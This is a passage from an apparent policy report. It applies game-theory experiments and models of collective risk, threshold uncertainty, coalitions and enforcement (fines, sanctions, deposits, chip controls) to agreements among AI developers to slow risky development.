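In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every student paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account held at least €120 at the end, everyone kept the rest of their money. Otherwise, they all lost it with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group. Students saw each other's payments after every round but could not talk.

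Ten groups played at each level of risk. The third column shows how much a player can expect to keep if nobody pays. If all six players pay their fair share, the group reaches the target and each player keeps €20.

| Chance of losing everything | Groups that reached €120 | Expected amount kept if nobody pays |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €36 |

At a risk of 10%, missing the target was the sensible result, since reaching it would have cost more than it saved. At 50%, the two outcomes were worth the same on average. Only the 90% groups clearly stood to gain by cooperating, yet half of them still missed the target. These groups were in an assurance game. If the other five members had paid €100 between them, the sixth would keep €20 by paying the last €20 but could expect only €4 by paying nothing.

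A player who pays in this game loses nothing further to those who don't, so there is no exposure loss. The same is true of most later experiments. They show whether people can trust each other enough to reach a target they all want, but provide little evidence about rivals that profit by attacking the cooperators' market or security.

### Uncertainty about where the danger begins

The €120 target stands for a danger threshold, the point at which a catastrophe occurs. In climate policy this might be a temperature, and in AI a level of capability beyond which developers lose control of their systems. Negotiators choose a participation threshold, but they can only estimate a danger threshold.

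In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), 400 students played a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten others at €1 each. Every chip bought earned €0.05 for each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips in total, each member lost €15. Before the single round of buying, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

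Some groups knew both the threshold and the loss in advance. For others, a spinning wheel set the loss (between €10 and €20), the threshold (between 100 and 200 chips) or both after everyone had bought their chips.

| What the players did not know | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average group pledge | Average group purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 147 | 151 |
| Size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 144 | 156 |
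| Threshold | 0 of 10 | 158 | 77 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 155 | 80 |

Players cooperated no less when they didn't know how bad the catastrophe would be. When they didn't know the threshold for catastrophe, they pledged slightly more but bought half as many chips. In each of the two groups that failed with a known threshold, a single player had bought far fewer chips than promised.

Uncertainty about the threshold reduces what a player loses by buying one fewer chip. Suppose a group is about to buy exactly enough chips to be safe. If the threshold is known to be 150, a player who buys one fewer expensive chip saves €1 but causes a loss of €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, buying 199 chips instead of 200 raises the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. The player saves €1 and gives up about €0.20, of which €0.15 is added risk and €0.05 is what the chip would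 have earned. The other nine players have the same incentive, so the group does not stay at 200.

The narrower the range of possible thresholds, the more each chip reduces the risk. With these payoffs, full cooperation is an equilibrium only if the range is no wider than about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested ranges narrower and wider than this, with ten groups of ten for each range.

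| Threshold | Risk removed by the last chip | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row had at least a 30% chance of escaping. The first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that the two papers probably share these groups, and these rows should not count as independent confirmation.

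The same effect appears with the five developers in the earlier example of a step, where success was worth 15 to each party, cooperating cost 5 and success required four cooperators. If the developers think the required number is equally likely to be any number from one to five, each additional cooperator raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points, which is worth 3 to each party. This is the straight-line case, in which defection is the dominant choice. If they can narrow the required number to either four or five, the fifth cooperator raises the chance by 50 percentage points, which is worth 7.5, and everyone cooperating becomes an equilibrium again.

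*Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* points out that a large emitter such as China or the United States would have a selfish reason to cut emissions if its cuts were necessary to avoid a known threshold and it was confident that enough others would act. A leading AI developer might reason the same way, but only if it knew fairly precisely where the danger begins. Developers do not agree on what the dangerous capability is, let alone how close their models are to it, so each can tell itself that one slightly larger training run is unlikely to cross the threshold.

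However, how precisely parties must know the threshold depends on how much they stand to lose. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, a loss of €95 instead of €15 would make full cooperation an equilibrium even if the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200. A party that sees an AI catastrophe as an enormous loss to itself could therefore hold back despite great uncertainty about the threshold, while one that expects a serious but survivable accident would need a much better estimate.

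A participation threshold can make up for some of this uncertainty. Suppose the five developers have no idea how many cooperators safety requires, but their agreement binds nobody unless all five join. Each developer can then prevent the agreement from taking effect by staying out, even though its choice may not determine whether a catastrophe occurs. But the threshold affects only the decision to join. A member can still exceed the limit by a little, much as the students bought fewer chips than they had pledged.

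### Repeated rounds and early warnings

Unlike Barrett and Dannenberg's students, developers and states can watch what others do and adjust. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) used the ten-round game with groups of six. Each player started with $40 and lost 90% of what remained if the group missed the threshold. The 240 participants, recruited at an Australian university, exchanged proposals and pledges before the first and sixth rounds.

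Nine of the ten groups that knew the threshold was $120 reached it, but among the ten that knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, three paid in $120. The average payment fell less sharply, from $119 to $101. Players who can see what others have paid may be slower to give up on them, although this game also differs from Barrett and Dannenberg's in its costs and penalties.

Two more sets of groups began with the wide range and received an unexpected warning halfway through. In one set, the warning narrowed the range to between $84 and $156, and four of ten groups reached $120. In the other, it narrowed the range to between $108 and $132, and seven did. With so few groups, the difference between seven and three could be due to chance. Only two of the seven raised the $132, or $22 from each player, needed to be certain of safety.

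Hurlstone and colleagues also describe two experiments that tested other ways to help groups reach a target. In one, three of the six players had paid nothing in the first three rounds and the other three had paid the maximum. Groups tended to stay in this pattern, but many more succeeded when players could announce what they intended to pay, because the richer players, who had paid nothing, promised to make up the difference. In the other, adding an intermediate target halfway through modestly improved the chance of reaching the final one. An AI agreement could similarly set an early, easily checked deadline, such as a date by which every developer must admit inspectors.

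A newer and larger experiment, reported in Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, tests the effect of warning players that the danger is closer than they thought. It recruited 750 people online, who played in groups of five, and each player had 40 tokens. Each row of the table covers 25 groups.

| What players knew about the threshold | Target counted as success | Groups that reached it |
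|---|---|---|
| Exactly 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 50 to 150 | 100 | 80% |
| Exactly 150 | 150 | 64% |
| 100 to 200 | 150 | 28% |
| 50 to 150, then 135 to 165 after round five | 150 | 28% |
| 50 to 150, then 145 to 155 after round five | 150 | 36% |

At the lower target, uncertainty did not significantly reduce payments, unlike in the earlier experiments. Hurlstone and colleagues attribute this to the narrower range they used. At the higher target, over a third of groups failed to reach it even though they knew exactly what they had to pay.

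Players gained less from cooperating at the higher target. A player who pays a fair share of 30 tokens keeps 10 if the group succeeds and 1 if it fails. If nobody pays, everyone keeps 4. A player who expects the group to fail without their share should therefore pay only if they think the chance that the others will do their part is above one third. At the lower target, where a fair share is 20, that chance need only exceed one ninth. Members of an AI agreement likewise need more trust in one another to accept a strict limit that barely leaves them better off than to accept a moderate one, even when nobody disputes that the strict limit is necessary.

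The warnings raised payments but came too late for most groups. A group that had paid 60 tokens by the halfway point needed another 90 to reach 150, and could pay at most 100 in the remaining rounds. Tests for dangerous capabilities could give AI developers similar warnings. These would be more useful if the agreement already specified what members must do when a model fails a test, since negotiating a response after the warning would use up time the group may need to act.

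### Coalitions that leave a free rider outside

A catastrophe in these games hits everyone, including those who contributed nothing, whereas the outsider to a partial coalition does well because the members restrain themselves. In the public goods game with four players, ten units each and a doubling of the pot, each player has 10 if nobody contributes. If three players bind themselves to contribute everything, each of them ends with 15 and the outsider with 25. The three gain 5 each, so on their own payoffs they should form the coalition.

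Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2009), let groups of four decide whether to form an organisation that would punish any member who failed to contribute in full. Players first said whether they wanted to join, then learned how many others did. The organisation formed only if all the prospective members agreed. It cost money to run and had no power over outsiders. Although an organisation of only some of the players can be an equilibrium in theory, subjects were reluctant to set up one that left somebody free to profit from it, and the ones they formed usually covered the whole group. Groups with an organisation contributed more and earned more.

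Later experiments let subjects vote on the minimum membership. In *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements*, the rule was highly effective when the best outcome required everyone to join. When the best outcome required only some of the players, subjects often deliberately blocked coalitions that would have made them money. Subjects are also less likely to form a profitable coalition when the gap between members' and outsiders' payoffs is larger, even if the coalition needs the same number of members.

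The previous section argued for a threshold of four out of five because it protects the agreement against one refusal. These experiments suggest that it may also cause refusals. Under that threshold, each member gets 5 and the outsider gets 12. A developer that dislikes being behind enough to subtract three quarters of the gap from its own payoff would value membership at slightly less than zero and prefer no agreement. Gerber and her co-authors compared three rules: everyone must join, some may stay out, or everyone must join but a second attempt allows a partial agreement. Relaxing the requirement did not lead to more institutions, and unanimity produced the best results because it left no room for free riding.

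Students may block a coalition out of a sense of fairness that company directors do not share. Directors and governments also have more to lose than a few euros if they reject an agreement that would benefit them, and professional negotiators can often find a payment or concession that the experiments did not allow. But directors care about relative position, which could also lead them to block a coalition, and a government would find it hard to defend a treaty that visibly enriched a rival.

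The preference for unanimity is less helpful in larger groups. When Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) increased the group size from four to eight and twelve, institutions almost never formed. If players refused independently of one another, the decline would be gentler. A unanimity rate of one half in groups of four would fall to a quarter in groups of eight and an eighth in groups of twelve. Players in a large group may expect somebody else to refuse and so stop trying. An agreement among five frontier developers would be close to the group size at which institutions form, but one that also needs chip makers, cloud providers and several governments would not.

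In laboratory experiments, coalitions that reduced what each member had to contribute did not attract more members, although Finus's theory of modest treaties predicts that they would. It worked better to have each member propose a minimum contribution and bind everyone to the lowest proposal, so no one had to contribute more than they had offered. Developers could set a training limit in the same way, but the least worried developer would then decide how strict it was.

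### Group size and perceived risk in a population

Experiments with people are expensive to repeat for every combination of group size, risk and cost, so some researchers simulate populations instead. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) models whether people who build AI will follow a voluntary code of ethics or safety. Its population has 100 members, divided at random into groups of up to 20 that represent, for example, laboratories or university departments.

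Everyone starts with an endowment of 1, and cooperating costs a fraction c of it. If the share of cooperators in a group reaches a critical level, nobody in that group loses anything more. If it does not, with probability r every member of the group loses a fraction m of the endowment. If the group succeeds, a cooperator ends with 1 − c and a defector with 1. If it fails, a cooperator can expect 1 − c − rm and a defector 1 − rm.

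One member at a time compares its payoff with a randomly chosen member's, rather than calculating its best reply, and is more likely to copy that member if that member's payoff is higher. Members also occasionally change their choice at random. Depending on the parameter values, the population ends up mostly defecting or mostly cooperating, or it has two stable states, one all defection and the other a mixture. In the last case, the mixture can be stable but rare, because random changes keep tipping the population back into defection.

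A member's cooperation changes the outcome only if the group is otherwise exactly one cooperator short of the threshold. A member therefore gains on average by cooperating if c is smaller than rm times the probability that the group is one short. The table applies this condition to a population in which half the members cooperate, each group needs half its members to cooperate, and rm is 0.5.

| Group size | Chance of being one short | Highest cost at which cooperating pays |
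|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% of the endowment |
| 4 | 38% | 19% |
| 10 | 25% | 12% |
| 20 | 18% | 9% |

Smaller groups do better because each member's choice is more likely to decide the outcome. In a very large group, one member's choice has almost no effect, and defectors end up better off because they avoid the burden of cooperating.

Only the product of r and m matters, so a 10% chance of losing everything has the same effect as a certain loss of a tenth. A larger product makes cooperation easier, as higher risk did in Milinski and colleagues' experiment. Both r and m reflect what members believe about the danger, and LaCroix and Mohseni suggest that overstating it may do less harm than understating it. Overstating it seems risky for an agreement that has to last for years, since parties that discover the exaggeration may stop believing later warnings.

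Raising the share of members who must cooperate generally makes cooperation harder to establish. Consider a group of ten that needs nine cooperators. If half the population cooperates, a member has less than a 2% chance of being the deciding ninth cooperator, and cooperating is worthwhile only if it costs under 1% of the endowment. If 90% cooperates, the chance is 39% and cooperating is worthwhile at a cost of up to 19%. An agreement with a high threshold can therefore be stable once established but nearly impossible to start.

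LaCroix and Mohseni concluded that agreements should be easy to comply with, voluntary, limited to a few demands at first, and aimed at small, independent groups. They doubted that a single recommendation for UNESCO's 193 member states would be much more effective than the 84 sets of AI principles that already existed, and suggested letting states work out the details.

Their advice about small groups assumes that a group that fails harms only its own members, which suits professional ethics better than catastrophe. If one developer's AI could harm everyone, splitting five developers into separate agreements of two and three would not protect the careful group from the careless one. The model also leaves out exposure loss and assumes that those who say they will cooperate do so.

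### Evolutionary models of AI races

In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and colleagues use similar methods to study a race between development teams. Teams meet in pairs and choose whether to take safety precautions. An unsafe team moves s times as fast as a safe one but has a probability p of losing everything it has gained in a disaster. Two teams that make the same choice share the prize, and an unsafe team always beats a safe one. Teams then tend to copy those that earn more per unit of time.

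When the prize is close and large enough to outweigh all other income, all teams would be better off if everyone were safe, provided the risk p is above 1 − 1/s. However, imitation favours safety over recklessness only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe teams are one and a half times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between 33% and 78%, teams tend to become reckless even though they would all gain from being careful. Below 33%, the teams gain more from speed than they lose from the risk, so a rule that made everyone slow down would leave them worse off.

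The same payoffs determine the critical mass, here the share of other teams that must be safe before safety has a higher payoff than recklessness. This share is a/(1 − a), where a = s(1 − p).

| Risk of disaster, p | Share of safe teams needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | safety never pays |
| 70% | 82% |
| 80% | 43% |
| 90% | 18% |

A two-team model poorly represents an industry with several leading developers. If all n teams race at once and the fastest takes the whole prize, a group of safe teams is stable only when p is above 1 − 1/(ns). For s = 1.5, that threshold is 67% with two teams and 87% with five. The value of p above which everyone would prefer a safe race stays at 33%, so adding competitors widens the range of p in which they need an agreement. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with more rivals has less to lose by racing unsafely.

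Han's group has since added voluntary commitments to the model. Teams may promise to be safe, and only those that break the promise face a penalty. This rule can reduce recklessness where the danger is high without forcing precautions on teams whose work carries little risk, but someone has to detect and punish broken promises.

Cimpeanu, Han and others (2022) replaced random pairings with networks in which a few teams have many connections and most have only a few. This weakened the conflict between each team's interests and the collective interest, and persuading a well-connected minority could change the behaviour of the rest. Such a minority resembles Heal and Kunreuther's tipping sets, except that its influence comes from imitation instead of payoffs. OpenAI or Google might have this influence over smaller developers that copy their release practices. It is less clear that the leading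 companies would copy each other's caution, because they can work out for themselves how they would benefit from a rival's restraint.

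## Enforcement and the size of penalty it needs

In the model by Han's group, promises reduced recklessness because teams that broke them faced a penalty. How large a penalty has to be depends on the temptation gap, D(k) − C(k). A party that looks only at its own payoff keeps the agreed restraint if

expected penalty ≥ D(k) − C(k)

This is the compliance condition. The expected penalty is the chance that others detect and punish a defection times the size of the punishment. When the two sides of the condition are equal, the party is indifferent, and the examples below assume it complies.

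The table applies the condition to the five developers, without the catastrophe term.

| Others cooperating (k) | Expected penalty needed | Fine needed if half of defections lead to punishment | Fine needed if a tenth do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 40 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 60 |
| 1 | 8 | 16 | 80 |
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 100 |

An expected penalty of 2 is enough to keep a developer in the agreement while all the others comply. The penalty needed rises to 4 for each remaining member once one developer has left, and to 10 for a developer complying alone.

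Suppose the expected penalty is 5. If one developer defects, the other four stay, because each would gain only 4 by leaving, before the penalty. The defector gains only 2 by staying out, so it does better to return. But if two developers defect, each of the remaining three gains 6 by leaving, so they leave too and the agreement collapses. A developer therefore cooperates only if at least three others do, which is the same critical mass that a catastrophe term of 5 produced.

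The size of the penalty also determines how much the developers have to trust each other. A penalty of 2 supports full cooperation only if every developer expects all the others to comply, whereas a penalty of 10 makes complying the better choice whatever the others do. Raising the penalty from 2 to 10 makes no developer worse off as long as everyone complies and nobody punishes an honest developer by mistake.

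### Detection and delay

Large violations are easier to find than small ones. Aarne and Petrie suggest that an international body closely examine a random sample of about one in a thousand newly made AI chips for tampering. If a state slipped 1,000 compromised chips into production, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one, so a gain of 2 would require a fine of about 3.2. With 100 compromised chips, the chance falls below 10% and the fine rises to about 21, though a state would probably gain less from so few. Aarne and Petrie intend this to be one of several checks.

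Delay in detecting a defection increases the defector's gain and makes the punishment matter less to it. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a party gives to a payoff one round later. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next round is worth 9 now. To deter a developer from defecting, the fine has to be 2.2 if detection takes one round, 17.6 if it takes six, and 50.8 if it takes twelve. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so beyond some point a larger fine cannot make up for slow or unreliable detection.

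### When members impose the penalty

No world authority can fine a state, so the members of a treaty have to punish defectors themselves. Suppose each complying member adds t to the penalty, perhaps by closing its market to the defector. With k complying members, the total penalty is kt, so t must be at least (10 − 2k)/k.

| Others cooperating (k) | Total needed | Needed from each member (t) | Total if each adds 1 | Total if each adds 2 |
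|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 10 | – | 0 | 0 |

Each departure weakens enforcement because it raises what the others gain by leaving and removes a member who would punish them. If each member adds 1 to the penalty for leaving, the total is twice what is needed while everyone complies. After one departure, the remaining members face a penalty of 3 but would gain 4 by leaving. If each adds 2, the agreement holds after one departure but not after two.

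Punishing a defector usually lowers the punisher's own payoff. If four members can use sanctions to bring back a fifth, each member's payoff rises from 5 to 10 a round, which would justify a considerable sacrifice. Whether each member does its part depends on how much spare capacity the group has. If each can add only 0.5 to the penalty, the sanctions work only if all four take part, so every member is pivotal. If each can add 1, two members are enough, and each has a reason to leave the work to the others. Enforcement can therefore be weaker when each member can impose a larger penalty, unless the agreement specifies who must act.

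Sanctions that look severe may also fail to meet the compliance condition. *Assessing the impact of costly punishment and group size* (2016) points out that in a collective-risk game, like the one Milinski's students played, free-riding can still be more profitable even when players can punish. Whether it is depends on how likely the punishment is and how likely the group is to lose everything.

### Ending the agreement as a punishment

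The members could instead threaten to abandon the agreement. Suppose the game repeats without a known end and everyone follows the rule that one defection ends cooperation for good, which game theorists call the grim strategy. A developer that complies gets 10 in every round, worth 10/(1 − δ) in total. One that defects gets 12 once and 0 from then on. Complying is at least as good if

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 12

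which requires a discount factor of only 1/6. Even very impatient developers would comply.

Slow detection does little harm here. If the others take m rounds to notice a defection, the condition becomes δ^m ≥ 1/6. With δ at 0.9, the threat still deters defection when they need 17 rounds.

The four remaining members may not carry out the threat to dissolve the agreement because, as with Pettit's free rider, they do better by continuing. They get 5 each if they continue and 0 if they dissolve it. If they continue, the defector gets 12 in every round instead of only once.

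The grim strategy passes one common test of credibility because, once everyone else has gone back to defecting, a developer that cooperates alone gets −10 instead of 0. But all five developers would gain by returning to cooperation together. For this reason, Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubted that threats which also hurt the punishers can deter anyone who is able to talk to them afterwards. *The Theory of Full International Cooperation* (2004) describes how an offender could escape punishment by inviting the others to renegotiate and pointing out, correctly, that everyone gains by skipping it.

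### Punishments that survive renegotiation

Farrell and Maskin call a strategy weakly renegotiation-proof if it never requires the players to follow one course when another course within the same strategy would be better for all of them. The grim strategy fails this test because everyone prefers its cooperative phase to its punishment phase. There is a simple remedy for two players, the case they analyse. In the report's first table, an offender could make amends by cooperating for one round while its partner defects. The partner gets 4 in that round instead of the usual 3, so it has no reason to forgive the offence early.

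*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) extends this strategy, known as Getting-Even, to any number of countries. For one round, the offender cooperates while all the others defect, and then everyone cooperates again. This punishment is severe enough to deter the five developers, because an offender gets 12 and then −10, a total of 2 over two rounds, instead of the 20 it would get by cooperating. An offender would also accept the punishment to be readmitted if its discount factor is at least one half.

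However, the four punishers get only 3 each from the offender's lone cooperation, and they would get 10 each if they forgave it at once. Written in the notation used here, Barrett's condition for a threat that they would not renegotiate is

D(1) ≥ C(n − 1)

The five developers fail this test by a wide margin. With the same benefit, cost and exposure loss, a group of three would also fail, since each would get 3 by punishing and 4 by forgiving. Only a group of two would pass, since each would get 3 by punishing and 1 by forgiving.

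The condition can hold for a very large group, but only if cooperation achieves little. In one of Barrett's examples, 150 countries can sustain full cooperation, but each gains only 1 because it bears a cost of 149 for a benefit of 150.

Barrett's conclusion that no strategy can do better than Getting-Even depends on requiring all the punishers to prefer punishment to forgiveness. Under Farrell and Maskin's definition, a single objector is enough to block forgiveness. Suppose the five developers respond to a defection by letting one injured member ignore the limit for a round while everyone else, including the offender, keeps it. The exempted member gets 12 instead of 10, so it will not agree to forgive. The offender gets 12 and then 5, which is less than the 20 it would get by complying in both rounds. All five would follow this rule if their discount factor is at least 0.8. The weakness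 is that the other three innocent members get only 5 in the punishment round and would gladly pay the exempted member to give up its turn. In AI, the punishment would also mean a second round of unrestrained development.

Punishment is easier to sustain when members can cut off the offender and keep cooperating among themselves. *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement* (Ali, Miller and Yang, 2017) studies games in which many partners punish a player that cheats one of them. If all players can see each other's actions, the possibility of renegotiation does not weaken enforcement. Selling chips or sharing test results creates separate partnerships of this kind. Slowing frontier development does not, because members cannot stop an offender from benefiting from their restraint.

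### Leads that the others cannot recover

All these punishments reduce what a defector gets in later rounds, so they work only if the others can still affect its payoff by then. Suppose a defector has a chance q of gaining a decisive lead before the others respond. If it succeeds, it gets 20 in every later round, twice what it got by cooperating. Otherwise, cooperation ends and it gets 0.

| Chance of a decisive lead (q) | Discount factor needed for compliance |
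|---|---|
| 0% | 0.17 |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 40% | 0.5 |
| 50% or more | none is high enough |

The threat of future punishment normally deters a patient developer more than an impatient one. Here that holds only up to a point, because a patient developer also puts more value on a permanent lead. Once the probability q that a defector wins outright reaches one half, threatening to end the agreement cannot deter it. Faster detection helps mainly by keeping q low.

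How quickly the other parties can respond to a violation depends partly on how the agreement works. Aarne and Petrie compare two uses for their proposed chip devices. In a verification agreement, the devices only report how each side uses its chips, so a side that learns of a violation can immediately use its own chips without restriction. This keeps the violator's lead small but could start an extremely fast race, because both sides have large amounts of computing power available. In an agreement that builds the rules into the chips, violations are harder, but a state that gets around the rules gains more because its rivals' chips are still restricted.

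### Open withdrawal and secret cheating

So far, a developer has faced the same calculation whether it leaves an agreement or secretly breaks it. Barrett argues that a treaty able to deter withdrawal gets compliance "free of charge", because a cheating member can do no more harm to the others than it would as an outsider.

Barrett was responding to a dispute about whether treaties need penalties at all. Chayes and Chayes had observed that few treaties authorise sanctions and that members seldom use them. They concluded that states comply mainly because international norms require it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that compliance is high because most treaties require little that states would not have done anyway. Barrett tested the first view by assuming that every signatory complies, and found that this did not increase cooperation.

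In the five-developer example, only four developers would sign even if all signatories were certain to comply, the same number as with a participation threshold of four. The fifth would stay out because the signatories' compliance does not penalise an outsider.

Barrett claims that an agreement able to deter withdrawal needs no further penalty to deter cheating. This assumes that the other members can see cheating as easily as withdrawal. A developer that withdraws from an AI agreement alerts its rivals, while one that cheats in secret gets a head start and keeps the advantages of membership. An agreement can therefore keep its members from leaving and still fail to stop them from cheating.

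### Fines that honest developers can accept

A very high fine can deter cheating, but inspectors make mistakes, and a developer that intends to comply may refuse to join if a false accusation could ruin it. In a simple model from 2026, these two considerations set a minimum and a maximum for the fine.

A developer can join and follow the rules, join and cheat in secret, or stay outside and get 0. Let V be the value of membership, R the cost of keeping the restraint, G the additional gain from cheating, H the cost of hiding it and F the fine. A cheating member pays the fine with probability p and an honest member with probability q. The payoffs are:

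Honest member: V − R − qF

Cheating member: V + G − H − pF

Honesty pays better than cheating if (p − q)F is greater than G + R − H. As long as inspectors accuse the guilty more often than the innocent, this gives a lower bound:

F > (G + R − H)/(p − q)

Honest membership is better than staying outside if V − R − qF is greater than 0, which gives an upper bound:

F < (V − R)/q

The value of membership, V, rises with coverage, the share of frontier AI capacity that is inside the agreement and verified. In the model's illustration, V is 0.8 times coverage, so it is 0.48 when coverage is 60%. R is 0.20, G is 0.35 and H is 0.10, and the unit could be billions of euros. A cheat pays the fine 50% of the time and an honest member 6% of the time. The lower bound on the fine is then 0.45/0.44, or about 1.02, and the upper bound is 0.28/0.06, or about 4.67. These bounds change with the two probabilities.

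| Chance that a cheat pays (p) | Chance that an honest member pays (q) | Fine must exceed | Fine must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 1.02 | 4.67 |
| 25% | 6% | 2.37 | 4.67 |
| 15% | 6% | 5.00 | 4.67 |
| 50% | 12% | 1.18 | 2.33 |
| 50% | 20% | 1.50 | 1.40 |

No fine works in the third and fifth rows, because any fine large enough to deter cheating would also drive honest developers away. Adjusting the fine cannot solve this problem when an agreement can barely tell cheats from honest members. Better detection widens the range of workable fines by lowering the minimum, and fewer false accusations widen it by both lowering the minimum and raising the maximum.

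Honest developers will join only once coverage reaches (R + qF)/0.8, the level at which an honest member's payoff is zero. With a fine of 1.46, at which honest membership beats both staying outside and cheating by the same margin, this threshold is 36%. A fine of 3 raises it to 47.5%. If coverage is below about 33%, no fine both deters cheating and keeps honest developers in. A new agreement with few members may therefore have to start with light fines and good inspections, then raise the fines as it grows.

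The model understates how hard it is to get developers to join an agreement to slow development, because it assumes a payoff of 0 for outsiders however many others join. In the five-developer example, the fifth developer gets 12 by staying out and at most 10 by joining. No fine on members can induce it to join, and a higher fine makes membership even less attractive. A participation threshold of five would reduce the outsider's payoff to 0. With the first row's probabilities, any fine between about 4.5 and 167 would then deter secret cheating and keep honest developers in. Without such a threshold, the agreement needs some way to penalise outsiders or reward members.

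### Comparing the instruments

Fines work only against parties that have accepted someone's authority to collect them. The other enforcement instruments differ in who bears the burden of using them, when they take effect, and how well they work when violations are detected slowly.

| Instrument | Who bears the cost | When it acts | What slow detection does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade measures | The target, and members that trade with it | Once a party stays out or others catch it cheating | Lets a secret cheat keep its markets |
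| Denial of chips | The target and the chip makers | Gradually, as the target's existing chips fall behind | Gives the target time to stockpile |
| Benefits for members only | The members that supply them | From the day a party joins | Lets a secret cheat go on receiving them |
| Deposits | Every member, which loses the use of its money | Payment comes first, forfeit after detection | Requires a longer wait for refunds |
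| Contracts signed before play | The defector alone | Once somebody establishes a breach | Lets gains outgrow the agreed loss |
| Threats of sabotage | The target, and the attacker if the target retaliates | While the project is under way | Can make the threat worthless |

#### Trade measures

The Montreal Protocol banned trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and later in some products that contained them. Barrett considers this an important difference from the Kyoto Protocol, which had no comparable way to deter free riders. But he found that protecting the ozone layer was so valuable that every industrial country would have wanted to ban the chemicals even if no other country did. The treaty still had to attract poorer countries and stop production from moving to countries outside it. Its success is therefore weaker evidence about an AI limit that leading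 developers would not keep on their own.

In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a broader measure for climate policy. Members of his "climate club" would adopt a common minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of the emissions from producing them. In his simulations of 15 world regions, tariffs of a few per cent produced wide participation at a moderate carbon price, but a much higher price was hard to sustain even with a 10% tariff. This fits the compliance condition, since a more demanding restraint creates a larger temptation.

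Trade measures can be more credible than a threat to abandon the agreement, because those who impose them may benefit. Suppose the four cooperating developers could avoid the exposure loss of 2 by shutting the fifth out of their markets. Each would get 7 instead of 5, which would give them a reason to keep the ban in place. But the ban would prevent only the part of the exposure loss that comes from customers in those markets. It would not remove a military lead, and customers would complain more as the banned models pulled further ahead.

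A tariff on non-members also needs little monitoring, since everyone can see who has joined, but it does nothing about members that cheat in secret.

#### Denial of chips

Denying chips to a defector punishes it and limits what it can do once it stops complying. Chip makers lose sales, so they may resist unless others compensate them. A ban on new sales leaves the defector with the chips it already has, which might be enough for a short race.

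Aarne and Petrie's devices could make denial much faster. A chip would need new signed software at regular intervals, perhaps monthly at first, and would lock itself if none arrived, so members could disable chips they had already sold. But any state whose signature was essential could also blackmail the whole industry by threatening to withhold it. Letting a single state extend the current software would remove that danger, but a cheating state could then keep its own chips running under old rules. Aarne and Petrie mention one remedy, requiring a larger share of signatures, but this would bring back some of the risk of blackmail.

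#### Benefits for members only

An agreement can close the temptation gap by rewarding members instead of punishing defectors. In the five-developer example, a benefit worth 2 to each member would keep the last developer in. The members must supply this benefit, worth 10 in total for all five, in every round, whereas a penalty that deters all defection is never imposed. It therefore makes sense to choose something they can share easily, such as test results, help with security or recognition of one another's safety certificates.

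If every member adds the same amount to what the others receive, the arithmetic is the same as when members impose sanctions. Each member has to contribute 0.5 when there are four other members, but 3 when there are only two. Such a club is attractive once it is large but hard to start on its own.

#### Deposits and contracts signed before play

A fixed end date undermines the threat of punishment. If the five developers know that the tenth round is the last, they all defect in it because nobody can punish them afterward. Since cooperation will collapse in the tenth round whatever they do in the ninth, they also defect in the ninth, and so on back to the first.

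*Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) shows how deposits can prevent this. After each round, every party may pay money to a neutral intermediary, which returns it at the end unless that party has defected. For the five developers, a deposit of 2 paid just before the last round is enough if an earlier defection would end cooperation. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting one round to get the deposit back costs each developer only 0.2. Salizzoni and colleagues find that collecting deposits late is generally cheapest, but recommend collecting them sooner when early withdrawal is the main danger, as it often is in international agreements.

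Deposits can also make up for a threat that the members would not carry out, but a milder response to defection calls for a larger deposit. If the other four would go on cooperating after a defection, a developer that defects at the start gains 2 in each of the ten rounds, so its deposit would have to be 20, ignoring discounting. Once one developer has left, each of the remaining four would gain 4 a round by leaving too, so each would need a deposit of 40 to keep it in.

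A deposit ensures that a penalty can be collected, but the intermediary still has to observe what every party does to detect violations. If inspectors need a year to uncover a violation, the intermediary must keep holding the money for a year after the restraint ends.

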